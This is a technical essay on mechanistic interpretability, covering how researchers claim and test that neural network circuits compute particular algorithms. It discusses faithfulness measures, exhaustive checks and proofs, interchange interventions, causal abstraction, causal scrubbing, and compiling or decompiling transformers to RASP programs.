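# Describing neural network circuits as algorithms and checking them on small inputs

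## What it means to say that a circuit computes an algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how the internal parts of a trained neural network produce its outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this work to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read. Nobody writes the network's procedure. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are right, and those numbers encode whatever procedure results. Researchers who recover a procedure often claim that "this part of the network computes that algorithm", and their evidence is often that the two agreed on every input they tried. How much that agreement proves depends on which of several things the claim means.

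### Layers, tokens and attention

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights learned during training, and adds up the products. It usually then applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, commonly one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and passes the new list on. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same after training.

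Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or, in toy experiments, single integers. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. Each position then has its own running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to the stream instead of overwriting it. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. One layer adds something to it, and a later layer can read what was added.

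Two kinds of component do the adding. Blocks called MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) work on one position at a time. Attention heads move information from one position to another, and each head does two separable jobs. It compares the current position's vector with those at the positions up to and including it, which yields a set of weights that sum to one and settle which tokens the head reads. Its value path settles what it copies from them. In the notation of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), slightly simplified, the head's contribution at position i is

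hᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · W · xⱼ, summed over positions j ≤ i,

where xⱼ is the residual stream at position j, Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight and W is a matrix fixed in training. A head can therefore put all its weight on the right token and still copy the wrong thing from it.

After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

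### Circuits and what they leave out

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out the example that most later papers lean on. They gave GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, unfinished sentences to complete. In one of them Mary and John have gone to the store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", and over 100,000 such sentences the model scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A short procedure would do the job: find all the names so far, drop any name that occurs twice, output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Some of them detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and others copy the surviving name to the output. (There are also heads that push against the right answer, and backup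 heads that take over only when someone disables the usual ones.)

Those 26 heads and their connections form a circuit, a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. The three-step procedure is the abstract algorithm, their readable description of what the circuit computes. The circuit does arithmetic on vectors and contains no "names" or "duplicates", so researchers have to specify which activations stand for which of the algorithm's variables.

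The components in a circuit depend on signals from components outside it. To run the circuit by itself, researchers use ablation, which replaces the activity of everything outside the circuit with zero, an average or some other fixed value. Zero is a poor choice because later components may rely on the average level of a signal, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it. They used averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which preserved the grammar but removed the information about who was who. The replacement values can determine the result of the test. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the test could not rank one set of heads above another when the replacement values were far from the heads' normal outputs, but averages over matched prompts restored the ranking.

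Faithfulness is how closely the circuit (or the algorithm) matches the full network, by a stated measure on a stated set of inputs. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use the ratio

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m measures how strongly the logits favour one answer over another, N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. Suppose the full network scores 3.5, the fully ablated one 0.5 and the circuit 2.9. Then f is 2.4 divided by 3.0, or 0.8. A circuit can also score above 1, if the ablation happens to remove components that were working against the answer; a set of 189 heads in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* did better alone than the intact model.

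Mueller and colleagues rightly object that researchers often define faithfulness ad hoc and use it for two different purposes. Some use it to measure how well the circuit performs the task, and others to measure how closely it matches the network's behavior, including its mistakes. In the second sense, a perfectly faithful circuit reproduces the network's flaws, so faithfulness alone cannot show that the circuit or the network computes the right answer.

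A claim's domain is the set of inputs it covers. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the domain was the set of sentences generated by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, which is narrower than all English sentences with two names. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 sentences testing whether GPT-2 small matches verbs to singular or plural subjects. The templates fell into two groups, and the circuits overlapped heavily within each group but shared almost no connections between groups. A claim about "the circuit for subject-verb agreement" therefore has no definite meaning unless it specifies the templates.

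### Three claims in one sentence

Saying that a circuit computes an algorithm can mean that the circuit gives the algorithm's outputs, or that it also goes through the algorithm's internal steps. It usually also suggests that both will hold on inputs nobody has tried.

Two circuits can produce the same outputs through different steps, even in a tiny network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, whose output always equals x₂. One circuit inside it just passes x₂ along. Another computes x₁, separately computes whether x₁ and x₂ differ, and combines the two so that x₁ cancels out. The two circuits agree on all four possible inputs, so no test of outputs can show which one the network uses. For this reason, *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) also requires each step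 of the description to match the corresponding part of the network, with high probability over a stated distribution of inputs. One way to test the steps is an interchange intervention, which gives an internal part of the network the value it has for a different input.

Even a well-understood circuit can fail on untried inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code with nearly all weights held at zero, which makes the circuits much easier to read. One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. The average tracks how deeply the list is nested when the list is short, but in a long list the same brackets make up a smaller share of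 the tokens. The average then falls, and the model closes a nested list with one bracket instead of two. Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found the same weakness in ordinary models of similar ability.

Someone who had tested that circuit only on short lists could have described it as "counts nesting depth" or as "averages brackets and applies a threshold", but only the second description also fits its behavior on long lists.

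### What makes a check small

Researchers call a check small for different reasons, and the reasons have different consequences.

Researchers may have sampled only a few inputs from a large domain. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, scored each of their circuits on 200 held-out prompts, a typical number. Researchers may also have kept the inputs short, as with the lists above, or used a narrow vocabulary or number range. The network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) adds numbers modulo 113 and has no token for a larger number, so 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs cover every sum it can be given. The arithmetic questions in *MIB* also stop at two digits, but the models tested are general language models that also accept three-digit numbers, so checking every two-digit sum doesn't show what happens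 with three-digit ones.

Input length matters because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to output the largest of several integers between 0 and 63. They used sequences of length 4, which give 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, because that was the longest length at which running every input was feasible. Each additional token multiplies the count by 64, so sequences of length 10 give 64¹⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, inputs. At a million inputs per second, checking them all would take about 17 seconds at length 4 and more than 36,000 years at length 10.

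In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a hardware circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. It had 2⁵⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all would have taken over 10,000 years. Testing only a sample could miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra therefore proposed reasoning from the multiplier's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box. Neural network circuits appeal to researchers largely for the same reason, since knowing the mechanism may mean they do not need to run every input.

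### Tests, exhaustive checks and proofs

A test runs the network on part of the domain. A single failure refutes the claim that the network is correct, but passing every test doesn't rule out failures on untested inputs. *NCPU* (2026) includes two networks trained to add 8-bit binary numbers. On the full set of 65,536 pairs, they got 7 and 6 wrong. A test of 1,000 random pairs on the worse network would have had about a 90% chance of finding no errors.

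An exhaustive check runs the network on every input in a finite domain. Eleven of the thirteen 4-bit adders in *NCPU* passed such a check, with all 256 pairs correct. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) does the same for a circuit that picks the matching closing quotation mark in a model of GPT-2's scale, on all 1,280 inputs of its domain. Such a check settles the outputs on that domain, except that computers round when they add, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Spec2Weights* (2026) gives conditions under which the order makes no difference and the check counts as a proof. The check doesn't cover inputs outside the domain, and the same paper points out that a network gives no warning when its answers there are wrong. A check can also be limited to a particular number of steps. The adders in *NCPU* work by repeating an update, and the check read their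 answers at step 128. When four of them were run for longer, three had lost most of their correct answers by step 256.

A proof covers every input in the domain, including those nobody has run. Enumeration is the most laborious kind. Other proofs reason from the weights and can cover domains that could never be fully enumerated, though they may establish something weaker than perfect correctness, such as a certified bound on the error rate. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) contrasts earlier computer-assisted proofs about a trained transformer, which fixed the input size, with a proof that a trained adding network is correct for numbers of every length. But a proof about outputs, like a test of outputs, doesn't establish which steps the network uses to compute them. For example, Hadad and colleagues' two toy circuits are provably equivalent but compute their outputs in different ways.

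### The argument from agreement

Written out, the usual inference from a successful check to a correct network runs as follows.

1. The circuit agrees with the algorithm on every tested input.
2. The tested inputs represent the rest of the domain.
3. The same mechanism runs on the rest of the domain.
4. Therefore the circuit computes the algorithm correctly everywhere in the domain.

Premise 1 can fail unnoticed if "agrees" means a good average score, because the two can still disagree on individual inputs. Premise 2 can fail on ordinary inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found that the Mary-and-John circuit differed most from GPT-2 small when the object changing hands was a kiss or a necklace. Premise 3 can fail even within what looks like a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same tasks, and each variant's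 circuit remained faithful on the other in only 43 pairs. Premise 3 cannot make up for a gap in premise 2, because a mechanism can run on a new input and still get it wrong. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), models that used their numeric circuit on sums written in words did not always reach the right answer.

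## When an algorithm is a correct description of a network's inner steps

Suppose a network always adds three numbers, a, b and c, correctly. It might add a and b first and then c, or b and c first and then a. Both orders give the same sum, so even a complete list of the network's answers would not show which order it uses. To find out, researchers have to interfere with the computation partway through.

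### Swapping in a partial sum

The usual tool is the interchange intervention. Researchers run the network on a source input and record the activity of one internal part. They then run it on a base input, replace that part's activity with the recorded activity, and let the later layers run. They make the corresponding swap in the abstract algorithm and compare its output with the network's.

Suppose the base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network normally outputs 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 7). If the part stores a + b, its value on the source is 9, and the network will add the base's c to get 9 + 3 = 12. If the part stores b + c, its value on the source is 12, and the network will add the base's a to get 12 + 1 = 13.

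Some pairs of base and source inputs can't distinguish the two hypotheses. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, both predict 12. The predictions coincide whenever a and c change by the same amount from base to source, which happens in 6.7% of all pairs of single-digit inputs. A result that distinguishes these two hypotheses can still fit other hypotheses. In the earlier example, a part that stores a + c would also give 13 (4 + 7 from the source, plus 2 from the base). A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab, which works through a similar adder, counts one matching swap as evidence but requires agreement on all inputs.

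Both hypotheses can also pass on the same network. For example, a network might have three hidden neurons that each copy a different input, and an output neuron that adds them up. Swapping the first two neurons together gives the source's a and b plus the base's c, as (a + b) + c predicts. Swapping the last two together gives the output that a + (b + c) predicts. This network adds all three numbers at once and never forms a partial sum, yet both algorithms match it on every possible swap. So a perfect match shows that a part carries the information in a variable and that the rest of the network uses it as the algorithm would, but not that the network computes the variable as a separate step.

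### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the general definition behind these swaps. It describes both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a rule that computes its value from the other variables. In the network, or low-level model, the variables are neurons and the mechanisms are the weighted sums and non-linear functions. In the algorithm, or high-level model, the variables might be a, b, c, a partial sum and a total. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value and recomputing everything downstream.

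An alignment map connects the two models. It assigns each high-level variable its own group of neurons. The groups don't overlap, and some neurons may belong to none of them. For each group, the map also has a function that translates the neurons' activity into a value of the variable. In the copying network, the group for a + b is the first two neurons, and the function adds their activities. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) applies the same definition to learned groups of variables and uses the term "fiber" for the set of all activity patterns that translate to the same value. For example, the patterns (4, 5) and (2, 7) are both in the fiber over 9.

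Write L for the network, H for the algorithm, and Solve for the values that all of a model's variables take once it has run. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that the alignment map covers,

τ(Solve(L under i)) = Solve(H under ω(i)),

where τ translates a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the algorithm. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the algorithm.

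Geiger and colleagues hand-build a small network that an algorithm describes exactly. Its input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct output is "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. The algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, checks whether the second pair matches, and then checks whether the two answers agree. In the network's first hidden layer, four neurons represent the first answer and four others represent the second. The alignment map leaves out the second hidden layer. The equation holds for every intervention that the map covers, and Geiger and colleagues provide code that confirms this.

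The definition doesn't require the algorithm to be short, so researchers have to make readability a separate requirement. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every circuit is an interpretation of itself, under a map that changes nothing.

### Scoring a partial match

Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. If the base and the source are always the same input, IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. A network can have perfect ordinary accuracy and still have an IIA below 100%, according to the Stanford AI Lab's post.

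IIA is one of many possible measures of faithfulness. In Geiger and colleagues' general version, the researcher chooses how to compare two states, which interventions to try and how often, and how to combine the results into one number. IIA is the average rate at which the outputs match exactly. Using the largest error instead of an average would give a worst-case measure. Geiger and colleagues leave these choices open because, they argue, safety may require a perfect match on some inputs and much less on others.

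An average can also hide where the failures are. Suppose an algorithm correctly describes the network on 90% of inputs, and a swap fails whenever the base or the source comes from the other 10%. IIA is then 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, but failures scattered evenly over all inputs could produce the same figure. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) therefore groups inputs by whether they can stand in for one another in swaps, and trains a classifier to assign new inputs to these groups. The claim can then be limited to a narrower set of inputs on which it may be accurate.

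Even an IIA of 100% doesn't guarantee a causal abstraction, because the score compares only outputs while the definition compares every variable. Erik, a researcher who compared several of these methods on the Alignment Forum, gives an extreme case. If the network and the algorithm both output a constant, the algorithm can contain any intermediate steps at all and still score 100%. (Palumbo and colleagues' axioms close this gap by checking each step as well as the output.)

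Swapping one part at a time can miss another kind of error. Erik describes a network that makes the same calculation five times and outputs the majority answer. Changing one of the five copies never changes the output, so an algorithm that wrongly gives the copies different jobs can pass every test that swaps only one part. Swapping several parts at once, from different sources, exposes the mistake. But it also puts the network into states that no ordinary input produces, and Erik is unsure how much those states should count when the aim is only to explain ordinary behavior.

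### How swaps multiply the inputs

A domain of N inputs contains N² pairs of base and source inputs. Swapping two parts at once from separate sources gives N³ combinations. Geiger and colleagues' shape network has 3⁴ = 81 inputs, so there are 6,561 swaps for each single variable and 531,441 for the two variables together. A computer can easily run all of these. The network that adds numbers modulo 113 has about 163 million pairs, which is still practical.

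An exhaustive check of a network's outputs can be easy even when an exhaustive check of its inner steps is impractical. Gross and colleagues' maximum-finding transformers can process every input in 17 seconds. At that speed, testing swaps between all 2.8 × 10¹⁴ pairs of inputs would take nearly nine years, and testing swaps from two sources would take about 150 million years.

The structure of the network sometimes reduces the work. In these transformers, the activity at the second position depends only on the first two tokens, so it can take at most 64² = 4,096 values. Trying each one on every base input would take about 19 hours. Researchers cannot assume that two activity patterns are interchangeable just because the algorithm gives them the same value, since the swaps are meant partly to test this. If the network's structure doesn't reduce the work enough, they have to test a sample of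 the swaps, and their claim about the inner steps rests on that sample even if they have checked every output.

### Looking along a direction

So far each variable has had its own neurons, but real networks often spread a variable over many neurons, each of which also carries parts of other variables. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons that hold two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, rotated by 20 degrees. The first neuron's value is roughly 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂, and the second's is −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, so swapping either neuron's value transfers a mixture of both inputs. If researchers rotate the coordinates back by 20 degrees, each new axis carries exactly one input, and swapping along that axis transfers only that input.

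In a trained network nobody knows the angle. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds it by optimization. A researcher picks an algorithm, a layer, and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy. The method then repeats these steps:

1. Run the network on a base and a source, and rotate both activity vectors at the chosen layer.
2. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
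3. Rotate the result back and let the remaining layers run.
4. Compare the output with what the algorithm gives after the same swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the difference.

The network's own weights never change. If the rotation still works on new pairs, researchers take that as evidence that the chosen directions carry the variable. Geiger and colleagues say that the weights of a network trained on the shape task give no insight into whether it uses the pair-by-pair algorithm, but that the search can find a rotation under which it does. Asiaee (2026) writes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that distributed alignment search has made interchange interventions practical in large language models.

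The search doesn't remove the ambiguity in the three-number example, though. In the copying network, one direction carries a + b (equal parts of the first two neurons) and another carries b + c. DAS could find either one, depending on which algorithm the researcher was testing.

### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan and colleagues at the AI safety group Redwood Research introduced a related test called causal scrubbing. It also replaces activity from one input with activity from another, but it uses only swaps that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. Researchers swap within a fiber and check that nothing changes, whereas an ordinary interchange intervention may move a variable from one fiber to another to test for the predicted change.

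Suppose the base is again (1, 2, 3) and the hypothesis is that a certain neuron stores a + b. Causal scrubbing replaces the neuron's activation with its activation on a source that has the same partial sum, such as (0, 3, 8). If the neuron stores a + b, the output stays at 6. If it stores b + c instead, its value becomes 11, the network adds 1, and the output changes to 12. Causal scrubbing also gives the parts of the network that are irrelevant under the hypothesis activations from random inputs, which should not change the output either.

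Causal scrubbing also separates the routes by which information travels. Suppose one early attention head feeds two later ones but, under the hypothesis, matters to only one of them. The method treats the early head as two copies, one per route, and can give the copies different inputs. It can therefore mix more inputs than swaps on the original network allow, and can detect errors that those swaps miss. However, Erik points out that one run can take time exponential in the size of the hypothesis.

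Causal scrubbing is more lenient in other respects. It compares the average output before and after scrubbing, so an error that raises the output on one input can cancel an error that lowers it on another. It also always accepts the hypothesis that every detail of every part's activity matters, because that hypothesis allows no swaps. Erik concludes that neither method is stricter overall, because each accepts some explanations that the other rejects.

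### When the map can do anything

All of this depends on the alignment map, and the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit how complicated the map may be. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the map could be any reversible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any such function is allowed, then under five assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task matches any network that solves it on every interchange intervention. The test then can't distinguish between algorithms that solve the task.

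The assumptions are fairly mild. The inputs must be countable, as all possible texts are. Different inputs must produce different activity at every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some activity that leads to it. The network must solve the task, and it must be deep and wide enough to hold every variable in the algorithm in the right order.

The proof constructs the map. Every input produces a different pattern of activity, so the pattern identifies the input. The map re-encodes each pattern so that each coordinate alone also identifies the input. This is possible because there are only countably many patterns and uncountably many real numbers. One can then read the value of any variable in any algorithm from any coordinate.

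The map must also handle swaps, after which some coordinates identify the base and others the source. Such a combination never occurs on an ordinary input, so the designer can map it to any pattern. If the algorithm under test is (a + b) + c, the designer maps the mixture of (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 7) to a pattern that the later layers turn into 12. For a + (b + c), the designer picks a pattern that leads to 13. Infinitely many patterns lead to each output, so the designer never runs out. The finished map is an enormous lookup table of the right answers for whichever algorithm is under test.

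The proof assumes numbers of unlimited precision, and it doesn't show that training can find such a map. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to find one by training, and compared three kinds of map: one that left the neurons unchanged, rotations of the kind DAS uses, and a reversible neural network.

The first experiment used the task of comparing two pairs, with random vectors in place of shapes, and a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons. With rotations, IIA for the pair-by-pair algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the two equality variables were easier to find in the earlier layers. With a ten-layer neural network as the map, that difference disappeared, and IIA was close to perfect at every layer. Maps of this kind also reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights. But one algorithm, which copies the first item and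 does the rest in a single step, stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small, because the information seemed to be present in the network. So in practice a flexible map can match algorithms to networks in many cases, but not in all the cases the theorem allows.

The second experiment used the Mary-and-John task and four Pythia language models, with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or the second person named. Only the two larger models learned the task, yet the non-linear map reached 100% IIA on all four models when their weights were random. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training began. Rotations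 scored much lower early in training, and their score roughly followed the model's accuracy.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A model with random weights doesn't, so the map must have supplied what the model lacked. It could do this because the activity passes through the map on every swap.

### Which maps to allow

One reply is to restrict the maps, as most researchers already do by using rotations. They usually justify this with the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store variables along directions, or in flat subspaces, of their activity. Network architecture gives the hypothesis some support, because each component begins by multiplying its input by a matrix and so can read off a direction in one step. A variable stored nonlinearly needs further computation before a component can use it, and a flexible map may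 be doing that computation itself. Sutter and colleagues' first experiment used a ten-layer map to describe a three-layer network.

But the linear hypothesis isn't true of every network. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which is a mild exception because a circle lies in a plane and a rotation can isolate a plane. The "onion" representations that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks are a harder case, and Geiger and colleagues cite them as features that need a non-linear map. For this reason they don't want to build linearity into the theory, and would treat any proposed way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test by experiment. Sutter and colleagues think this is circular, because an experiment that assumes a kind of map can't easily test whether that kind is right. They lean towards the linear hypothesis because the score for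 rotations followed the model's performance, but they admit they can't justify this formally. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that rotations too can learn part of the task.

*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) goes further and uses a map that isn't learned. It simplifies a network by replacing some of its mechanisms and keeping the rest, and the map only reads off the activations that were kept. The map therefore can't memorize answers, but it will also miss a variable that the network stores along an unexpected direction in activation space.

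I find generalization to new inputs a more convincing safeguard than any fixed rule about the form of the map.

 

The map in the proof is a lookup table, so it isn't guaranteed to work on inputs that weren't used to build it. In the main Mary-and-John experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used separate sets of names for training and testing on the 410-million-parameter model, the non-linear map failed on the version with random weights but still scored 100% on the trained version. Rotations did reasonably well on the trained version.

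New sentences were too weak a test, but new names separated a model that had learned the task from one that had not. Running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights is also a useful control, because if the copy scores as well as the trained network, the score reflects the map. Neither precaution identifies a unique algorithm, as the copying network shows. Sutter and colleagues recommend choosing the maps case by case.

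### Inputs that always agree

Restricting the map doesn't help if two mechanisms behave identically on the whole domain. A forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, gives a minimal example. A model has two inputs that are always equal on the domain. The first determines the output, and the second has no effect. An abstract algorithm that computes the output from the second input still passes as a valid causal abstraction, because the two inputs are always equal. Interchange interventions don't reveal the error, since their source inputs come from the same domain. The algorithm gives the wrong answer on inputs that differ, such as (0, 1).

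Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit is a less artificial example, because swaps between short lists may not distinguish a circuit that averages brackets from one that counts nesting depth.

One reader of the post replied that explanations often hold only on a narrow set of inputs, and that this one should include the condition that the two inputs are equal. The post's author agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but said the algorithm would still not be a good account of the mechanism because it would still describe the wrong cause. Another reader pointed out that the problem is general. For any abstraction that is valid on a finite domain, one can construct a second model that behaves identically on that domain but does not fit the abstraction on an input outside it. The author agreed, and said researchers need to work out which assumptions about networks would rule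 out such models.

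## Turning a circuit into a readable program

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing test an algorithm that a researcher has already proposed, usually after studying the network's activity by hand. Several groups have tried to make proposing an algorithm more systematic by writing it in a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The program gives a definite output for every input, so other people can run it and look for inputs where the network's output differs.

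### RASP

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language. A RASP program starts with the input tokens and their positions, and turns them into new sequences of the same length. Elementwise steps work on each position separately (doubling every number, for example) and correspond to the feed-forward layers, or MLPs. Two operations, select and aggregate, move information between positions and together correspond to an attention head. Select compares every pair of positions and marks those that meet a condition, such as "same token". Aggregate averages a sequence over the marked positions. The language has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

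Suppose the task is to count how often each token occurs, so that "a b c a" gives 2, 1, 1, 2. Selecting equal tokens selects two positions for each "a" and one each for "b" and "c". The answer is the number of selected positions, but aggregate can only average, and the average of any number of ones is 1. Weiss and colleagues solve this by adding an extra token at the start of the input. The program gives that token the value 1 and all others 0, and always selects it along with the equal tokens. The average is then 1 divided by the number of selected positions, including the start token.

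| Token | Selected positions | Average | 1 ÷ average − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | start, 1, 4 | 1/3 | 2 |
| b | start, 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| c | start, 3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| a | start, 1, 4 | 1/3 | 2 |

An attention head selects and averages, and the feed-forward layer after it computes the last column. The first "a" has to attend to the last one, so attention must work in both directions. In a GPT-style model, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the same program would give 1, 1, 1, 2.

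A RASP program also shows how many layers and heads are enough for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted size on eight tasks, with inputs of up to 100 tokens. The best run on each task reached 96% to 100% accuracy, but the attention patterns fully matched the program on only one task, counting with a start token.

A transformer trained to sort may use a very different algorithm from the RASP program for the same task. The program counts how many tokens are smaller than each token and then moves the token to that position, which takes two layers. A transformer with one layer and two heads did just as well, at 99.9% accuracy against 99.8%. It appears to have counted how often each of the 100 possible tokens occurred and worked out the sorted list from the counts. This method, called bucket sort, relies on the limited alphabet. Tests of the outputs on those 100 tokens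 can't distinguish it from the general algorithm.

A short RASP program for a task doesn't show that a network trained on the task runs that program. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) use a variant of RASP to predict which tasks transformers learn well, but they explicitly do not claim that the trained weights resemble the program's.

### Compiling a program into weights

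Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, wrote a compiler that turns a RASP program into a working transformer without any training. It has six steps:

1. Trace the program into a graph with one node per operation.
2. List every value that each operation could output.
3. Build an MLP for each elementwise step and an attention head for each select-aggregate pair, using a library of hand-designed parts.
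4. Assign the parts to layers so that each comes after the parts it depends on.
5. Give each operation's result its own dimensions in the residual stream.
6. Write out the weight matrices.

One of Lindner and colleagues' programs computes what share of the tokens so far are "x". The compiled network has a 14-dimensional residual stream, in which twelve dimensions hold the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the share. They compiled programs for all of Weiss and colleagues' tasks, after rewriting a few to suit the compiler.

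The second step requires a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length, so the compiler builds each network for a particular domain, even when the program has no such limits. Researchers know in advance which algorithm the network implements within that domain, so they can run an interpretability method on the network and compare the result with the program.

### Training networks that convert into code

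In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted the form their networks could take during training. Each variable has its own place in the residual stream. Each attention head compares one variable with another, using a table that specifies which values match. It then attends to exactly one token and copies a third variable from it.

Gradient-based training can't adjust all-or-nothing choices directly, so the method learns a probability for each option and gradually pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. After training, it keeps the most likely option for each choice and converts the network into Python code. The code computes the same function as the network by construction, so nobody has to test whether it matches.

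Friedman and colleagues trained such networks on a small in-context learning task, the RASP tasks, and two language tasks (finding names in text and classifying text). They report that the networks performed about as well as ordinary transformers of similar size.

The code can also show where a summary of the network is wrong. In the in-context learning task, Friedman and colleagues describe one head as outputting the token from the preceding position. The head's code is a table of ten positions. Most read from the position before, but position 9 reads from position 0. That exception may never affect an answer in their data, but a test of the summary on shorter inputs would have missed it.

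### Decompiling a trained transformer

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, started from small transformers trained in the ordinary way. They used their own dialect, D-RASP, which has the graded attention weights of real transformers where RASP has yes-or-no selection. Their method works as follows:

1. Rewrite the whole network as a program, with a separate variable for each route that information can take through the attention heads.
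2. Replace inputs to each operation with learned constants, and delete the inputs whose replacement barely changes the network's answers.
3. Try to split each MLP into parts that take one input each, and replace the parts with ready-made operations such as "pick the largest".
4. Try to replace the remaining matrices with ready-made ones, such as "same token" or "previous position".

The rewriting in step 1 is exact only if layer normalization can be replaced with a fixed rescaling without changing the answers. Layer normalization rescales a transformer's activity between blocks by an amount that depends on the input.

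The unpruned program can be huge. For finding the most frequent character in a string, a network with four layers of four heads became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which pruning reduced to three. A one-layer network for the same task became a 56-line program, which was reduced to an equivalent three-line program. This program averages the tokens in the string and uses each character's share as its score.

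Huang and colleagues trained networks with one, two or four layers on inputs of up to 50 tokens. For each task, they used the network that did best on long inputs. They counted a decompilation as successful if the program and the network gave the same answers at every scored position on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. The network was still accurate at 101 to 150 tokens on eight algorithmic tasks and 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule, such as balanced brackets). Decompilation succeeded on all eight of these algorithmic tasks and on 9 of the 14 languages. It failed on all six tasks where accuracy fell on longer inputs.

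Repeating the training with different random seeds gave messier results. Of the 80 networks trained on the eight algorithmic tasks, 56 could be decompiled and 56 stayed accurate on long inputs, but the two groups only partly overlapped. In one copying task, all ten networks stayed accurate but only seven could be decompiled. In a task that interleaves three majority votes, two of the ten networks could be decompiled, although none stayed accurate. A readable program can therefore describe a network well even when the network gets long inputs wrong.

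The 90% threshold also allows the program and the network to disagree on up to one input in ten. Parts of a program may still need interpreting. In the published programs, ready-made operations replaced only 34% of the select operations and 19% of the MLP operations, and people had to interpret the rest from heat maps and sample inputs.

The program for brackets nested up to four deep has one such line. An attention head averages the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token. An MLP then decides what may come next. Huang and colleagues illustrate its behavior on 11 sample inputs, and conclude that it allows another opening bracket only if the opening brackets outnumber the closing ones by less than four times the number of start tokens. There is one start token, so this correctly limits the nesting to four. In a longer string, the same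 surplus of opening brackets is a smaller share of the tokens, but the start token's share shrinks by the same factor. This avoids the problem in Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit, which compared the average with a fixed threshold. But Huang and colleagues inferred the MLP's rule from examples, so the rule could still fail on inputs they did not inspect.

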